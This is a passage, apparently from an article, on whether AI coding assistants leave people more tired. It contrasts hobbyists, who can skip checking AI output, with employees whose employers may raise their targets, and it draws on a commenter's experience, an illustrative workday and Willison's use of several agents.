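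Hobbyists face less of this. One of Newport's commenters, who isn't a trained developer, has built a timer app and a sound controller with AI and finds it fulfilling. But hobbyists can stop when they get bored, and nobody holds them to account for bugs, so they can skip the checking that employees find hard. If they turned out to be less tired, having no boss and supervising the AI less could both be reasons.

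Whether AI leaves employees more tired depends largely on whether their employers raise their targets. In the illustrative day based on SAP's ratings, AI made each hour harder but reduced the programmer's total effort, unless she filled the time she saved with more tasks. Willison, who has no manager, can raise his own target by starting another agent.
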